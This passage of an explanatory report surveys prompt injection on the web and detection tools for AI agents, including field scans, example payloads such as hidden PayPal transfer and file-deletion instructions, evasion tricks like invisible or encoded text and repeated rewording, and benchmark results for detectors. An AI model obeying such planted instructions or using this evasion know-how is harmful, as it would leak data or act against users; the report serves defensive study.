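| Check Point Research | Prompts that its AI security service observed | Not given | Detections of long injections up about fivefold from March to May 2026 | Check Point sells protection for agents |
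| Khodayari and colleagues | Archived web pages | 1.2 billion addresses | 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages | Research by a university, a research centre and an independent researcher |

Commercial interest affects what these companies publish, but it doesn't make their findings false, and they have data that outsiders can't get. A company that sells protection has more reason to describe a striking attack than to add that its customers encountered only a few. Google's interest is more mixed, since its own products would suffer if people thought agents were unsafe on the open web.

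### How common the injections are

Only Khodayari and colleagues give both a count and a total. They found at least one injection on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about eight in a million, and on 285 of 24.8 million sites, or roughly one in 87,000.

The researchers searched every page for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers then sorted the matches, partly in groups of similar cases, and kept those in which the text served as an instruction to a machine. They excluded tutorials and news articles that only quoted an injection. More than half of the matches turned out not to be injections.

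The paper's headline figure of 15,387 injections is larger because it includes 3,312 found through Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected devices and servers. The researchers queried both for pages containing the phrases, so these extra cases are useful as examples but don't measure prevalence. Check Point Research makes a small error by repeating the total as if all of it had come from the 1.2 billion addresses.

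Finding injections on eight pages in a million doesn't mean that an agent has an eight-in-a-million chance of encountering one, because agents don't visit pages at random. A single injection on a popular site could reach more agents than thousands on pages they rarely visit. An attacker targeting a particular company can also email the injection to it.

### Who plants them, and why

Khodayari and colleagues found that about 81% of the injections in the archive came from the site's own operator. Comments and other user contributions accounted for only 1.8%, although indirect injection is usually pictured as a stranger planting instructions in someone else's page. The remaining injections were in material that a site publishes for others, such as job advertisements.

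Many site operators don't want machines reading their pages. The researchers counted roughly 4,000 injections meant to protect content and 3,000 meant to expose AI visitors, compared with 1,500 that promoted or attacked someone's reputation. The most common template tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, so human visitors wouldn't notice them.

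Google found a similar mixture of pranks, requests to add context to summaries, attempts to promote a business, and traps for unwanted visitors, including a link to a page that never finishes loading. Only a few injections aimed to steal data, and these were unsophisticated. Others told the assistant to delete the files on the user's machine. Google thought them unlikely to succeed and attributed most of them to individual site authors who were experimenting or joking.

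Unit 42 judges similar material to be more serious. The largest group in its data, 28.6%, only tried to produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe. But data destruction came second with 14.2%, and Unit 42 classes that as critical. It grades severity by what the writer was trying to achieve, because it has little information about which injections work. A hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if the site's owner wrote it as a joke and no agent could have carried it out.

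Percentages without totals make the disagreement difficult to settle. Fourteen per cent could be three pages or three thousand.

Readers can judge Sewani's ten cases one by one. Some look criminal, such as a page with complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, intended for an agent that can make payments. Other cases seem less clearly criminal, such as a hidden copyright notice that also tells the model to write a poem about corn, which Sewani classifies as denial of service. Another page asks for an API key (a code that gives access to a paid service) and tells the assistant not to reveal "the flag". Contestants in hacking competitions search for a flag, so this page may well belong to a puzzle.

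The PayPal page also appears in Unit 42's article from the previous month, so adding up the two companies' findings would count it twice.

Sewani sees the identical wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues confirm the repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases. But such phrases are common online, and people could simply be copying jokes and tricks from one another. According to Help Net Security, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

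The best evidence of a determined attacker with a financial motive is a page that Unit 42 reported in December 2025. It advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page also hid 24 separate attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. The attacker used invisible lettering, several languages, encoded text and instructions that were assembled only after the page loaded, and labelled these methods in the page's code. Unit 42 calls the case a "bypass" of AI ad review in a heading, but says in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against a working system.

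The scans found few serious injection attempts on the open web, which bears on OWASP's explanation for its low incident count, that strong defences stop injections before they become incidents. Defences that stop an injection from working don't prevent anyone from putting one on their own website, so if criminals were trying hard on the open web and failing, the scans should have found many serious attempts. Criminals may have been deterred by good defences, or prefer email, or write injections that the scans don't recognise, but it is at least as likely that most of them had not yet bothered with web pages.

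### Whether attempts are increasing

Google's 32% rise compares two archives three months apart. Google published no counts, so the rise might be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The size of the archive also varies between two and three billion pages a month, and Google's post doesn't mention adjusting for this. Without an adjustment, a larger archive could contain more injections even if they were no more common on the web. Going from two billion pages to three would alone raise the count by half.

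Copying also makes counts of injections harder to interpret. Khodayari and colleagues found one template on 1,018 sites and another on 1,463 pages across only two sites. A monthly count can jump because the owner of one large site adds an injection to every page.

Check Point Research reports a larger rise, with detections of long malicious prompts increasing fivefold from March to May, while detections of short ones stayed roughly stable. Long prompts matter because an agent's prompt tends to contain whole web pages, documents and tool outputs, where attackers hide indirect injections. The figure shows the median detection rate for each month, which approached 1% in May, so it must have been about 0.2% in March.

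Check Point unintentionally offers an explanation for part of this when it says that prompts grew longer as more organisations adopted agents. To use invented numbers, if its detector flagged 2% of long prompts in both March and May, but long prompts grew from a tenth of all traffic to half, detections in long prompts would rise from 0.2% to 1% of all prompts, even though no long prompt had become more likely to contain an attack. This works only if the reported rate is a share of all prompts. Check Point's wording, "1% of observed prompts", suggests that it is, but the chart separates long prompts from short ones and could show a share of each.

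The detector itself is another possible cause. Let p be the share of prompts that contain an injection, t the share of injections that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless prompts that it flags by mistake. Then the share of prompts flagged is

p × t + (1 − p) × f.

When injections are rare, the reported rate depends almost entirely on f. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a hundred would report a rate of 1% even if nobody were attacking. An update to the detector, or a few new customers with unusual documents, could change t or f in a single month. Outsiders who don't know t and f can't work out how much p has changed.

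Check Point makes a stronger claim in its blog post about the report than in Check Point Research's summary. The summary says the pattern "suggests" that indirect injection is becoming more relevant to real operations. The blog post says indirect injection "has moved from proof-of-concept to operational threat", and goes on to describe products that protect against it.

An increase is still plausible. Both companies observed one, and Google argues that more agents with more powerful tools make better targets. But the two figures can't be combined into one trend, because Google's period ended before Check Point's began, and one company counted pages while the other counted prompts.

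### What the scans cannot see

A scan counts only the injections that its detector recognises. Sewani searched for four phrases that either tell a model to ignore its previous instructions or address it as a language model. Google used a longer list of similar phrases, as did Khodayari and colleagues, who report that 99% of the injections they found try to override the model's task directly. That figure is partly a result of their search, which looked for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

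All three searches would have missed the EchoLeak email, because it contained no such phrase and didn't address an AI. Real injections may be crude, as scans suggest, but crude injections are also the ones scans can find. Collections of real examples for testing detectors, such as BrowseSafe++, have a milder version of the same problem.

The scans also have gaps because of where they searched. Common Crawl stores what a website sends to a program that isn't logged in, and it leaves out most social media. It generally misses text that a page assembles in the browser after loading, which is one of the methods in Unit 42's advertisement. A site could also show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents. No public archive contains private email, shared documents or company chats, where a targeted attack would probably arrive.

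*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents? (2026)* looks for hidden text aimed at AI on GitHub, where coding agents routinely read other people's text. It covers problem reports, proposed changes, comments and project descriptions. The study separates attacks from hidden instructions that a project writes for its own agents, which a scan for suspicious phrases can't do alone. Such a scan could even mistake Unit 42's article for an attack, because it opens by telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

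Phrase searches miss subtle attacks and also match a lot of harmless text, so their counts can be too low or, before anyone reviews the matches, too high. Because most of its first matches were educational material, Google had its language model, Gemini, sort them by intent and then had people check the results. Neither step recovers injections that the first search missed.

### From an attempt to a success

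An injection on a web page works only if an agent reads the page, follows the injected instruction and has a tool that can carry it out. Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow such instructions by asking 13 models, over 5,200 trials, to summarize pages containing real injections.

When the researchers removed the page's code and supplied only plain text, smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials. When the format preserved the page's structure, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Structure helps a model distinguish text in comments or hidden elements from the article itself. A developer who strips the code from pages to save money may therefore be removing information the model needs to make that distinction.

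These rates apply to what people had put on the web by late 2025, much of it jokes and notices to bots. They don't predict how models would fare against someone who tests an attack before using it. Compliance in a summary also doesn't amount to harm. Returning random numbers, for example, is a nuisance, but it is far less serious than an unauthorized money transfer.

None of the other scans measured whether the injections worked. Sewani nevertheless writes that in every case a real-world action follows once an agent reads the page. His evidence shows the planted text, and the actions he describes are what that text was designed to cause.

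### Why incident counts are a poor measure

The cases above show why incidents are hard to count. EchoLeak is listed in the catalogue of flaws but has no known victims. The phishing emails were sent to real people, but they exploit no specific flaw that could be listed there.

Help Net Security reports 57 security advisories for n8n, a workflow automation tool, and 22 for Claude Code, the two highest totals among the agent projects that OWASP tracks. These counts partly reflect how many people are looking for flaws.

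Incident counts also depend on the unit chosen. A database could record Microsoft's report on manipulated memory as one technique, 31 companies or 50 cases. The number of affected users is unknown but might be far higher.

These counts, like OWASP's, can't be converted into a rate because they have no matching total. Companies that operate agents know how many tasks the agents perform, and some can search their logs for successful injections. None of the five scans had access to both the task totals and the logs.

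## How detection tools work and how they are scored

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) points out that a detector is the easiest defence to add to an existing agent, because neither the agent nor its model has to change. How much protection it gives depends on what information it receives and how rare attacks are among the texts it checks.

### Where a detector sits

Usually, the controller sends each tool output to the detector before adding it to the text the model reads. If the detector doesn't flag the output, the controller adds it unchanged. If the detector flags it, the controller either drops the output or stops the task and asks a person. Liu counts the task as lost either way if the output was harmless, which is slightly strict because an agent can sometimes finish without one of its sources.

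What counts as one output also matters. In the inbox example, a single tool call returned all twelve messages, so dropping the flagged output would also remove the eleven ordinary ones. The developer could have the detector check each message separately, but the detector would then have twelve chances to raise a false alarm.

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) notes that either an application's developer or the company that provides the model might run the detector. The developer can check what the application sends to the model, while the provider can check everything that reaches it. The provider can protect all its customers at once, but its detector must also handle chatbot conversations. People routinely give chatbots instructions and have little reason to attack themselves, so nearly every alarm on such a conversation would be false.

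Some detectors check what the agent does instead of what it reads. LlamaFirewall (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit that Meta uses in its own products, checks both. A small classifier called Prompt Guard 2 checks incoming text, and the toolkit drops a web page if the classifier flags it. Another component, AlignmentCheck, examines the agent's actions and halts the run if they no longer serve the user's goal.

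### Pattern rules and small classifiers

A pattern rule compares text with a list of phrases or character patterns and reports whether any of them match. LlamaFirewall lets developers add such rules. The rules are fast, and it is always clear why a text matched. But like the phrase searches in the field scans, they flag harmless text and miss injections that are worded differently.

A classifier learns the patterns from examples. Its developer usually starts with a small language model built to analyse text, often from the DeBERTa family, and trains it further on texts labelled as harmless or injected. The classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags the text if the score reaches a threshold, 0.5 by default. Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and the detectors from the security company Protect AI all work this way.

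These models take little computing power to run. Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that the larger version checks 512 tokens in 92 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, and the smaller one takes 19 milliseconds. They also changed how the model splits text into tokens, because attackers can disguise a phrase by breaking up its words or inserting spaces.

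Many of these classifiers can read only 512 tokens at once, which is a few hundred words, and web pages are often longer. Some ignore the rest, so an attacker can hide an injection further down the page. Prompt Guard's documentation tells developers to split the text into segments and use the highest score. This covers the whole page but raises the chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless segments, and its errors were independent, it would flag almost 10% of harmless pages that were ten segments long.

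Classifiers can also flag harmless text because it contains a word common in attacks. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) gave Protect AI's classifier a programmer's question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code. The classifier focused on the word "ignore" and flagged the question as an injection. Attacks in the training data often contain that word, so a classifier can label most of its training examples correctly by treating the word itself as evidence of an attack.

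To measure this problem, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three words typical of injections. To reduce it, they first trained a classifier in the ordinary way, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts using combinations of these tokens, added the texts to the training data, and trained the classifier again. They called the classifier InjecGuard. Liu found that its released version gives the same scores as the released version of PIGuard, so PIGuard probably works in a similar way.

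Some newer models still have this bias. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guard model Granite wrongly flagged 2 of 113 NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 12 of 113 with three, while some other models flagged none.

### Judges

A judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts to look for injections. It needs no special training, but it is larger and slower than a classifier. Some judges see only the suspect text. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called PromptArmor, which asks a language model to identify any injected instructions in the text.

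Liu also gave two judges the user's request. Each judge received the request and one tool output, with the question of whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The judge had to answer with one word, and Liu calculated its score from the probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible answers:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If the model gave "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 20%, with the rest spread over other words, the score would be 0.75. Scoring with probabilities gives a judge an adjustable threshold, which a plain yes or no would not.

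The wording of the question affects what a judge catches. Liu told his judges to answer "No" when a text contained ordinary requests between people. This rule might keep a judge from flagging much of an office's mail, but it might also make the judge miss something like the EchoLeak email, whose instructions seemed meant for the employee. The question also focused on actions, so it was less suited to catching an injection that only changes the agent's answer.

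AlignmentCheck judges the agent's behaviour. After each step, it receives the user's goal, a record of the agent's earlier steps, and the latest action with the agent's stated reasoning. It then reports whether the action serves the goal. Its instructions are to give the agent the benefit of the doubt.

In one test that Chennabasappa and colleagues describe, a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. AlignmentCheck approved the visit to the first site but flagged the agent's next step, which opened a third website that the user hadn't mentioned. The second check took about one and a half seconds, many times longer than a small classifier needs.

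In the inbox attack, AlignmentCheck would have a good chance of noticing when the agent tried to open the salary file, since summarizing the mail doesn't require that file. It would be less useful against the invoice email that Barracuda described, because there the agent makes no suspicious tool call and produces the summary the user asked for.

The judge is also a language model, so an attacker can write an injection aimed at it. LlamaFirewall reduces this risk by keeping tool outputs out of AlignmentCheck's input and having Prompt Guard 2 scan the input first. Some risk remains because the agent may repeat the attacker's words in its reasoning, which AlignmentCheck reads.

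### DataSentinel's planted secret

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) detects prompt injections by using a language model's tendency to follow them. Before the application uses the suspect text, a separate detection model receives it, preceded by the instruction "Repeat [secret key] once while ignoring the following text". The key is a random string of seven characters. If the text is harmless, the detection model should repeat the key. If the text contains an injection, the model may follow that instead and leave the key out.

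Write g for the detection model, s for the instruction containing the key k, and x for the suspect text. The rule is then

flag x if k does not appear in g(s + x),

where the plus sign means that one text follows the other.

An ordinary model used for detection misses some injections because it resists them and repeats the key. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their detection model to be more likely to follow injected instructions. This does no harm, since the model has no tools and the application never uses its answer.

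The training alternates between two steps. In the first, a program simulates an attacker by adjusting the text before an injection until the application's own model obeys the injection while the detection model still repeats the key. In the second, the researchers adjust the detection model so that it fails to repeat the key when it reads these attacks but still repeats it when it reads clean text. The simulated attacker knows the key, which a real one would not.

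The method doesn't use the application's own instructions, and a missing key doesn't prove an attack. Zou and colleagues found that DataSentinel flagged nearly every clean document in two collections of long texts. DataSentinel's designers also report that it works less well when the attacker's task is the same as the application's. For example, an attacker who wants a spam filter to approve a message can reword it without giving the filter a new task.

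### Reading the model's internal state

PIShield looks for injections using a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of the model. Zou and colleagues run an open model with eight billion parameters over the suspect text once, without generating an answer, and take the activations at the last token. These can carry information about the whole text because the model uses them to predict what comes next.

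A probe then turns the activations into a score. If h is the list of activations, the probe multiplies each number in it by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives w · h. It adds a constant b and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)).

Zou and colleagues trained the probe on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 texts into which they had inserted instructions. They tried every layer of the model and kept the one whose activations separated the two groups best.

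Other methods look for a change in what the model is doing. TaskTracker compares the model's internal state before and after it reads outside text. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and AttentionTracker checks whether those weights have shifted away from the original instruction.

AlignSentinel (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses attention in more detail. For a tool output, it records how strongly each token draws on each token of the user's request. A model has many layers, each with several attention heads, and every head calculates its own weight, so each pair of tokens has a list of weights. A tool output of 200 tokens and a request of 20 would give 4,000 such lists.

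The simpler version of AlignSentinel averages the lists and gives the result to a small neural network. The more accurate version processes each list before averaging, so that averaging is less likely to hide a few unusual pairs. Both versions classify the tool output as containing an instruction that conflicts with the user's task, an instruction that fits the task, or no instruction.

All these methods require access to a model's internals. A company that rents a closed model over the internet can't read its activations, but it can run a smaller open model over the same text. The detector then depends on how the smaller model represents the text, which may differ from how the agent's model does.

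| Detector | What it examines | What it produces | Knows the user's task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | Tool output | Match or no match | No |
| Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard | Tool output | Score | No |
| Liu's judges | User's request and tool output | Score | Yes |
| AlignmentCheck | User's goal, earlier steps and latest action | Whether the action serves the goal | Yes |
| DataSentinel | Tool output, placed after a secret | Whether the secret survives | No |
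| PIShield | Activations from reading the tool output | Score | No |
| AlignSentinel | Attention from the tool output to the request | One of three classes | Yes |

### Why the text alone can be ambiguous

A detector that doesn't know the user's task can't always tell whether an instruction is an injection. Jia and colleagues give the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar-checking tool, which returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity". This is an instruction inside a tool output, but the user wants the assistant to follow it.

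The same sentence can be legitimate in one task and an attack in another. Suppose an email says, "Send the March salary file to the accountant." If a worker has asked her agent to carry out the requests in her finance director's emails, and the director wrote this one, the agent should send the file. If she has asked only for a summary of the email, and a stranger hid the sentence under a signature, sending the file would leak it.

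A detector given only the sentence assigns it the same score in both emails, so any threshold either flags both or passes both. If a share q of the sentence's appearances are attacks, always passing it is wrong in a share q of cases, and always flagging it is wrong in a share 1 − q. When one appearance in ten is an attack, the detector must either miss every attack or block nine legitimate requests for each attack it stops. Training on more examples can't fix this, because the text is the same in both cases.

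Many attacks use wording that is suspicious in almost any context, and a text-only detector can concentrate on those. Meta's first Prompt Guard was designed to detect any attempt to redirect a model, but Chennabasappa and colleagues found that it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user or the application was trying to do. They limited Prompt Guard 2 to explicit tricks, such as telling the model to disregard its instructions, and they recommend AlignmentCheck for subtler attacks. A plainly worded request for the salary file is therefore largely outside what Prompt Guard 2 was designed to catch.

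PIShield assumes the opposite, that an instruction in outside data is itself the sign of an attack. Its training data fits this assumption, since the clean texts contained no injected instructions. A probe trained this way may work very well on web pages that should only contain information and still flag the grammar tool's advice. Many benchmarks would not reveal this problem. Jia and colleagues point out that several widely used ones contain attacks and plain information but no legitimate instructions, so they built one with all three. AlignSentinel made almost no errors on it, though Jia and colleagues wrote the benchmark themselves with help from GPT-4o.

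Knowing the user's request removes only some of the ambiguity. If the user asks an agent to pay an invoice, an attacker can send an invoice with the wrong bank account. Nothing in it conflicts with the request, so the detector would have to know which account was genuine. Zou and colleagues similarly argue that methods that look for a change of task may miss an injection closely related to the original task.

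### Closed services and undisclosed training data

Companies can also buy detection as a service, sending text to a vendor and receiving a verdict. In 2024 Li and Liu described one such commercial detector, Lakera Guard, and reported that its maker, Lakera, had not released the model or its training details. Outsiders could still test it by submitting texts, as Li and Liu did. Their comparison also used PINT, a set of test prompts produced by Lakera.

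The closed detectors from Microsoft and Check Point, mentioned earlier in the evidence on incidents, present the same problem. An outside tester can see which texts they flag, but can't tell whether a good score reflects general ability or earlier exposure to the test. Liu left commercial services out of his comparison because they are closed.

Downloadable detectors are not always much more open, because a company can publish a model without publishing its training data, as Meta and Protect AI had done when Li and Liu wrote. Of the fifteen detectors Liu tested in 2026, only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs came with enough information for him to check their training data against his tests.

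### Error rates and thresholds

A detector can make two kinds of mistake, so there are four possible results for each text.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Harmless text | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The true-positive rate is the share of injected texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags:

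TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

FPR = FP / (FP + TN).

Some studies report the false-negative rate, which is 1 − TPR. Others use "recall" as another name for TPR.

Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more injections but also causes more false alarms. A vendor could reach a TPR of 100% by flagging everything, so a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold.

To compare detectors fairly, researchers often fix the FPR. For TPR at 1% FPR, they find the lowest threshold θ at which the detector flags no more than 1% of harmless texts, and report the share of injected texts that score at least θ:

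TPR at 1% FPR = TPR(θ), where θ is the lowest threshold with FPR(θ) ≤ 0.01.

A common alternative, the area under the curve (AUC), summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen injected text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It can hide large differences at the thresholds people would use in practice. In Meta's own test on English jailbreaks, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 had 0.98, which makes the old model look slightly better. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the old model caught 21% of the attacks and the new one caught 98%.

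TPR at 1% FPR can also be imprecise when the test set is small, because it depends on the few harmless texts with the highest scores. One of Liu's sets had 585 harmless outputs, so an FPR of 1% allowed only five false alarms. For one of his judges, the resulting TPR was 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 75%. Liu also chose each threshold using the same harmless texts on which he tested the detector. This favours the detector, as he acknowledges, because a company has to set its threshold before it sees the texts it will screen.

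### When attacks are rare

Even with an FPR of 1%, a detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones, because harmless texts vastly outnumber injected ones in ordinary use. Jacob and colleagues call this the base-rate problem. If an agent receives 100,000 tool outputs, of which 100 contain an injection, a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% would flag 80 of the injections and 999 harmless outputs.

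| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 alarms, about 7%, are real. A person who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 18 hours, all but 80 minutes of it spent on harmless text. Liu and colleagues warn that developers may abandon a detector that raises too many false alarms.

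In general, if a share p of all texts are injected, the share of alarms that are real is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Many test sets contain equal numbers of injected and harmless texts. On such a set, almost 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real, but only because far more of the texts are attacks.

Even a perfect TPR would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 7% to 9%. Reducing the FPR helps much more, which is why Jacob and colleagues evaluate detectors at an FPR of 0.1%. Their detector caught 65% of injections at that rate on their benchmark. With the same 100,000 outputs, it would catch 65 injections and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly 39% of its alarms would be real.

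The figure of one injection per thousand outputs is an assumption. If an agent encountered injections as rarely as Khodayari and colleagues found them on the web, at about eight in a million, fewer than one in 1,500 of the first detector's alarms would be real. If someone deliberately targeted the agent, a much higher proportion of the alarms could be real.

### Whole tasks and repeated attempts

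Users notice failed tasks more than they notice error rates for single outputs. If a task involves n harmless tool outputs and one false alarm is enough to stop it, the chance that the detector stops the task is

1 − (1 − FPR)^n.

With an FPR of 1%, a task with four outputs has about a 4% chance of being wrongly stopped, and a longer task with 20 outputs has an 18% chance. Four is realistic for a short task, since the 97 tasks in one of Liu's test sets produced 339 outputs, or about 3.5 each.

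Repetition also helps the attacker. A detector with a TPR of 80% lets each injection through with a probability of 20%. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89, or about 89%.

This is the chance of getting past the detector, not of completing the attack.

Both calculations assume that the detector's errors are independent, which is seldom true. A detector that wrongly flags one calendar entry will probably flag others in the same format, so false alarms may be concentrated in a few kinds of task. If a detector always gives the same text the same score, an attacker who sends that text ten times still has only a 20% chance of getting through. But an attacker who can see which attempts fail, and rewrites the text each time, may do considerably better than 89%.

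## Tests on tool outputs: purpose-built detectors

Developers choosing a detector usually compare published scores, most of which come from tests on prompts or documents. In an agent, a detector mostly checks tool outputs such as bank records, calendar entries, product lists and one-line confirmations. In October 2026 Liu tested whether the published scores predict how well a detector performs on such outputs. He ran fifteen downloadable detectors and two judges on three test sets, two built from agents' tool outputs and one from documents.

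### The three test sets

The first set comes from AgentDojo, a simulation in which agents work on invented data. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four environments: an office with email, calendar and files; a Slack chat service; a travel agency; and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same environment gave 629 test cases. By June 2026 there were over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

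AgentDojo is mainly for testing agents. An ordinary program decides whether an attack succeeded, for instance by checking whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't want a language model to decide this, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the evaluator too. They also listed the correct tool calls for every user task, which let them place attacks in text the agent would read. Liu's method depends on that list.

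The second set, tau-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Its tools return records in the JSON data format, while AgentDojo's use YAML. Tau-bench includes no attacks, so Liu added some to the catalogue's product names, which sellers write on an online marketplace. He took the wording from InjecAgent, an older collection of 62 attacks on agents.

BIPIA, the third, is a collection of documents with attacks inserted at the start, middle or end. Liu used its emails, tables and answers to programming questions. Many detector developers report scores on BIPIA, but its documents are not the outputs of an agent's tools.

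### Getting labels without a model

To measure false alarms, a tester needs outputs that are certainly harmless. Liu had a program, instead of a language model, make the correct tool calls for each task in an environment without attacks and save each output exactly as the agent would have received it. This produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from tau-bench.

To get the injected outputs, he put an attack into every place where AgentDojo allows one and had the program repeat the same calls. He labelled an output injected if it differed from the one in the clean run, and harmless if it was the same. In the inbox example, the mail-reading tool would return different text once the stranger's message had arrived, while a calendar search would return the same text.

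Liu first searched the outputs for the attack's wording. But AgentDojo rearranges line breaks when it formats an output, so the search missed attacks that ran over several lines. Every output containing one of his three attack texts was therefore labelled harmless, and correct detections of those attacks would have counted as false alarms.

Replaying the correct calls leaves out the unnecessary searches a real agent makes and the error messages it gets, which its detector also has to read.

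### What the detectors caught

The table gives the true-positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) for six of the fifteen detectors. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender are small classifiers from 2026, intended for untrusted content that reaches agents. Prismor is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that its developer fine-tuned as a detector.

| Detector | AgentDojo | tau-bench | BIPIA |
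|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Results also differ between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and tau-bench. Prismor does well on AgentDojo and badly on tau-bench, while Sheltron, another detector from 2026, scores 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on tau-bench.

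Liu measured the agreement between test sets with Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of detectors and asks whether both sets put them in the same order:

correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other. The correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, which means that of the 105 possible pairs of the 15 detectors, 53 were in the same order in both rankings and 52 were in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.28 between AgentDojo and tau-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and tau-bench.

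None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with only fifteen detectors a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. Horizon-Labs ranks first on both agent benchmarks, and Wolf Defender ranks second on one and third on the other. A good result on one agent benchmark is therefore some evidence that a detector will do well on another, but a good result on BIPIA was almost useless for predicting performance on AgentDojo.

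Changing the attack wording within the same benchmark made much less difference. When Liu replaced his three AgentDojo attack texts with five others, Horizon-Labs caught 87.9% and PIGuard 7.9%.

The AgentDojo score also gives a detector equal credit for catching each of the three attack texts, although they don't succeed equally often. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that a message posing as an important note from the user succeeded in 57.7% of cases against GPT-4o, while the familiar request to ignore previous instructions succeeded in 5.4%. Both kinds are in Liu's main set.

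### What false alarms cost

At the default threshold of 0.5, some detectors are almost unusable on tool outputs. Results at a threshold chosen for a 1% FPR don't show this. The next table shows the share of harmless outputs that each detector flags at the default threshold, and the share of harmless tasks that it would stop.

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | tau-bench outputs flagged | tau-bench tasks stopped |
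|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |

The flagged outputs contained no instructions. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill, and the password tool returns a short record containing "Password updated." PIGuard gave this record a score of 1.00, the highest possible.

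Tests on ordinary prose wouldn't have revealed the problem, because ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. But detectors ranked similarly by false-alarm rate on the two agent benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.67. That makes the false-alarm rates the more dependable half of the study, and they don't depend on the attacker's skill.

Debenedetti and colleagues had found the same problem in 2024, when they added ProtectAI's detector to an agent that used GPT-4o and stopped the agent whenever the detector flagged an output. The attack success rate fell from about half to 8%, but the agent completed the user's task in only 21% of attacked cases, down from 50%. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since stopping at a real injection also ends the task, but the researchers concluded that the detector had too many false positives.

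On Liu's main AgentDojo set, the detector caught 58.6% of injections at the default threshold while flagging 20.0% of the harmless outputs. When he held false alarms to 1%, it caught 0.5%. The 8% alone can make the detector seem better at recognising injections than it is, because a detector that stops most tasks will also stop most attacks, some of them probably before the agent has reached the injected text.

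Changing the format of tool outputs can easily reduce false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records and gave PIGuard only the values, its FPR fell from 20.0% to 6.7% and it still caught about as many injections. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and labeling tau-bench's outputs as coming from a tool reduced its FPR from 85.6% to 4.4%. The weaker detectors remained weak, however. At a 1% FPR, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections without the field names.

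### What PIGuard had seen before

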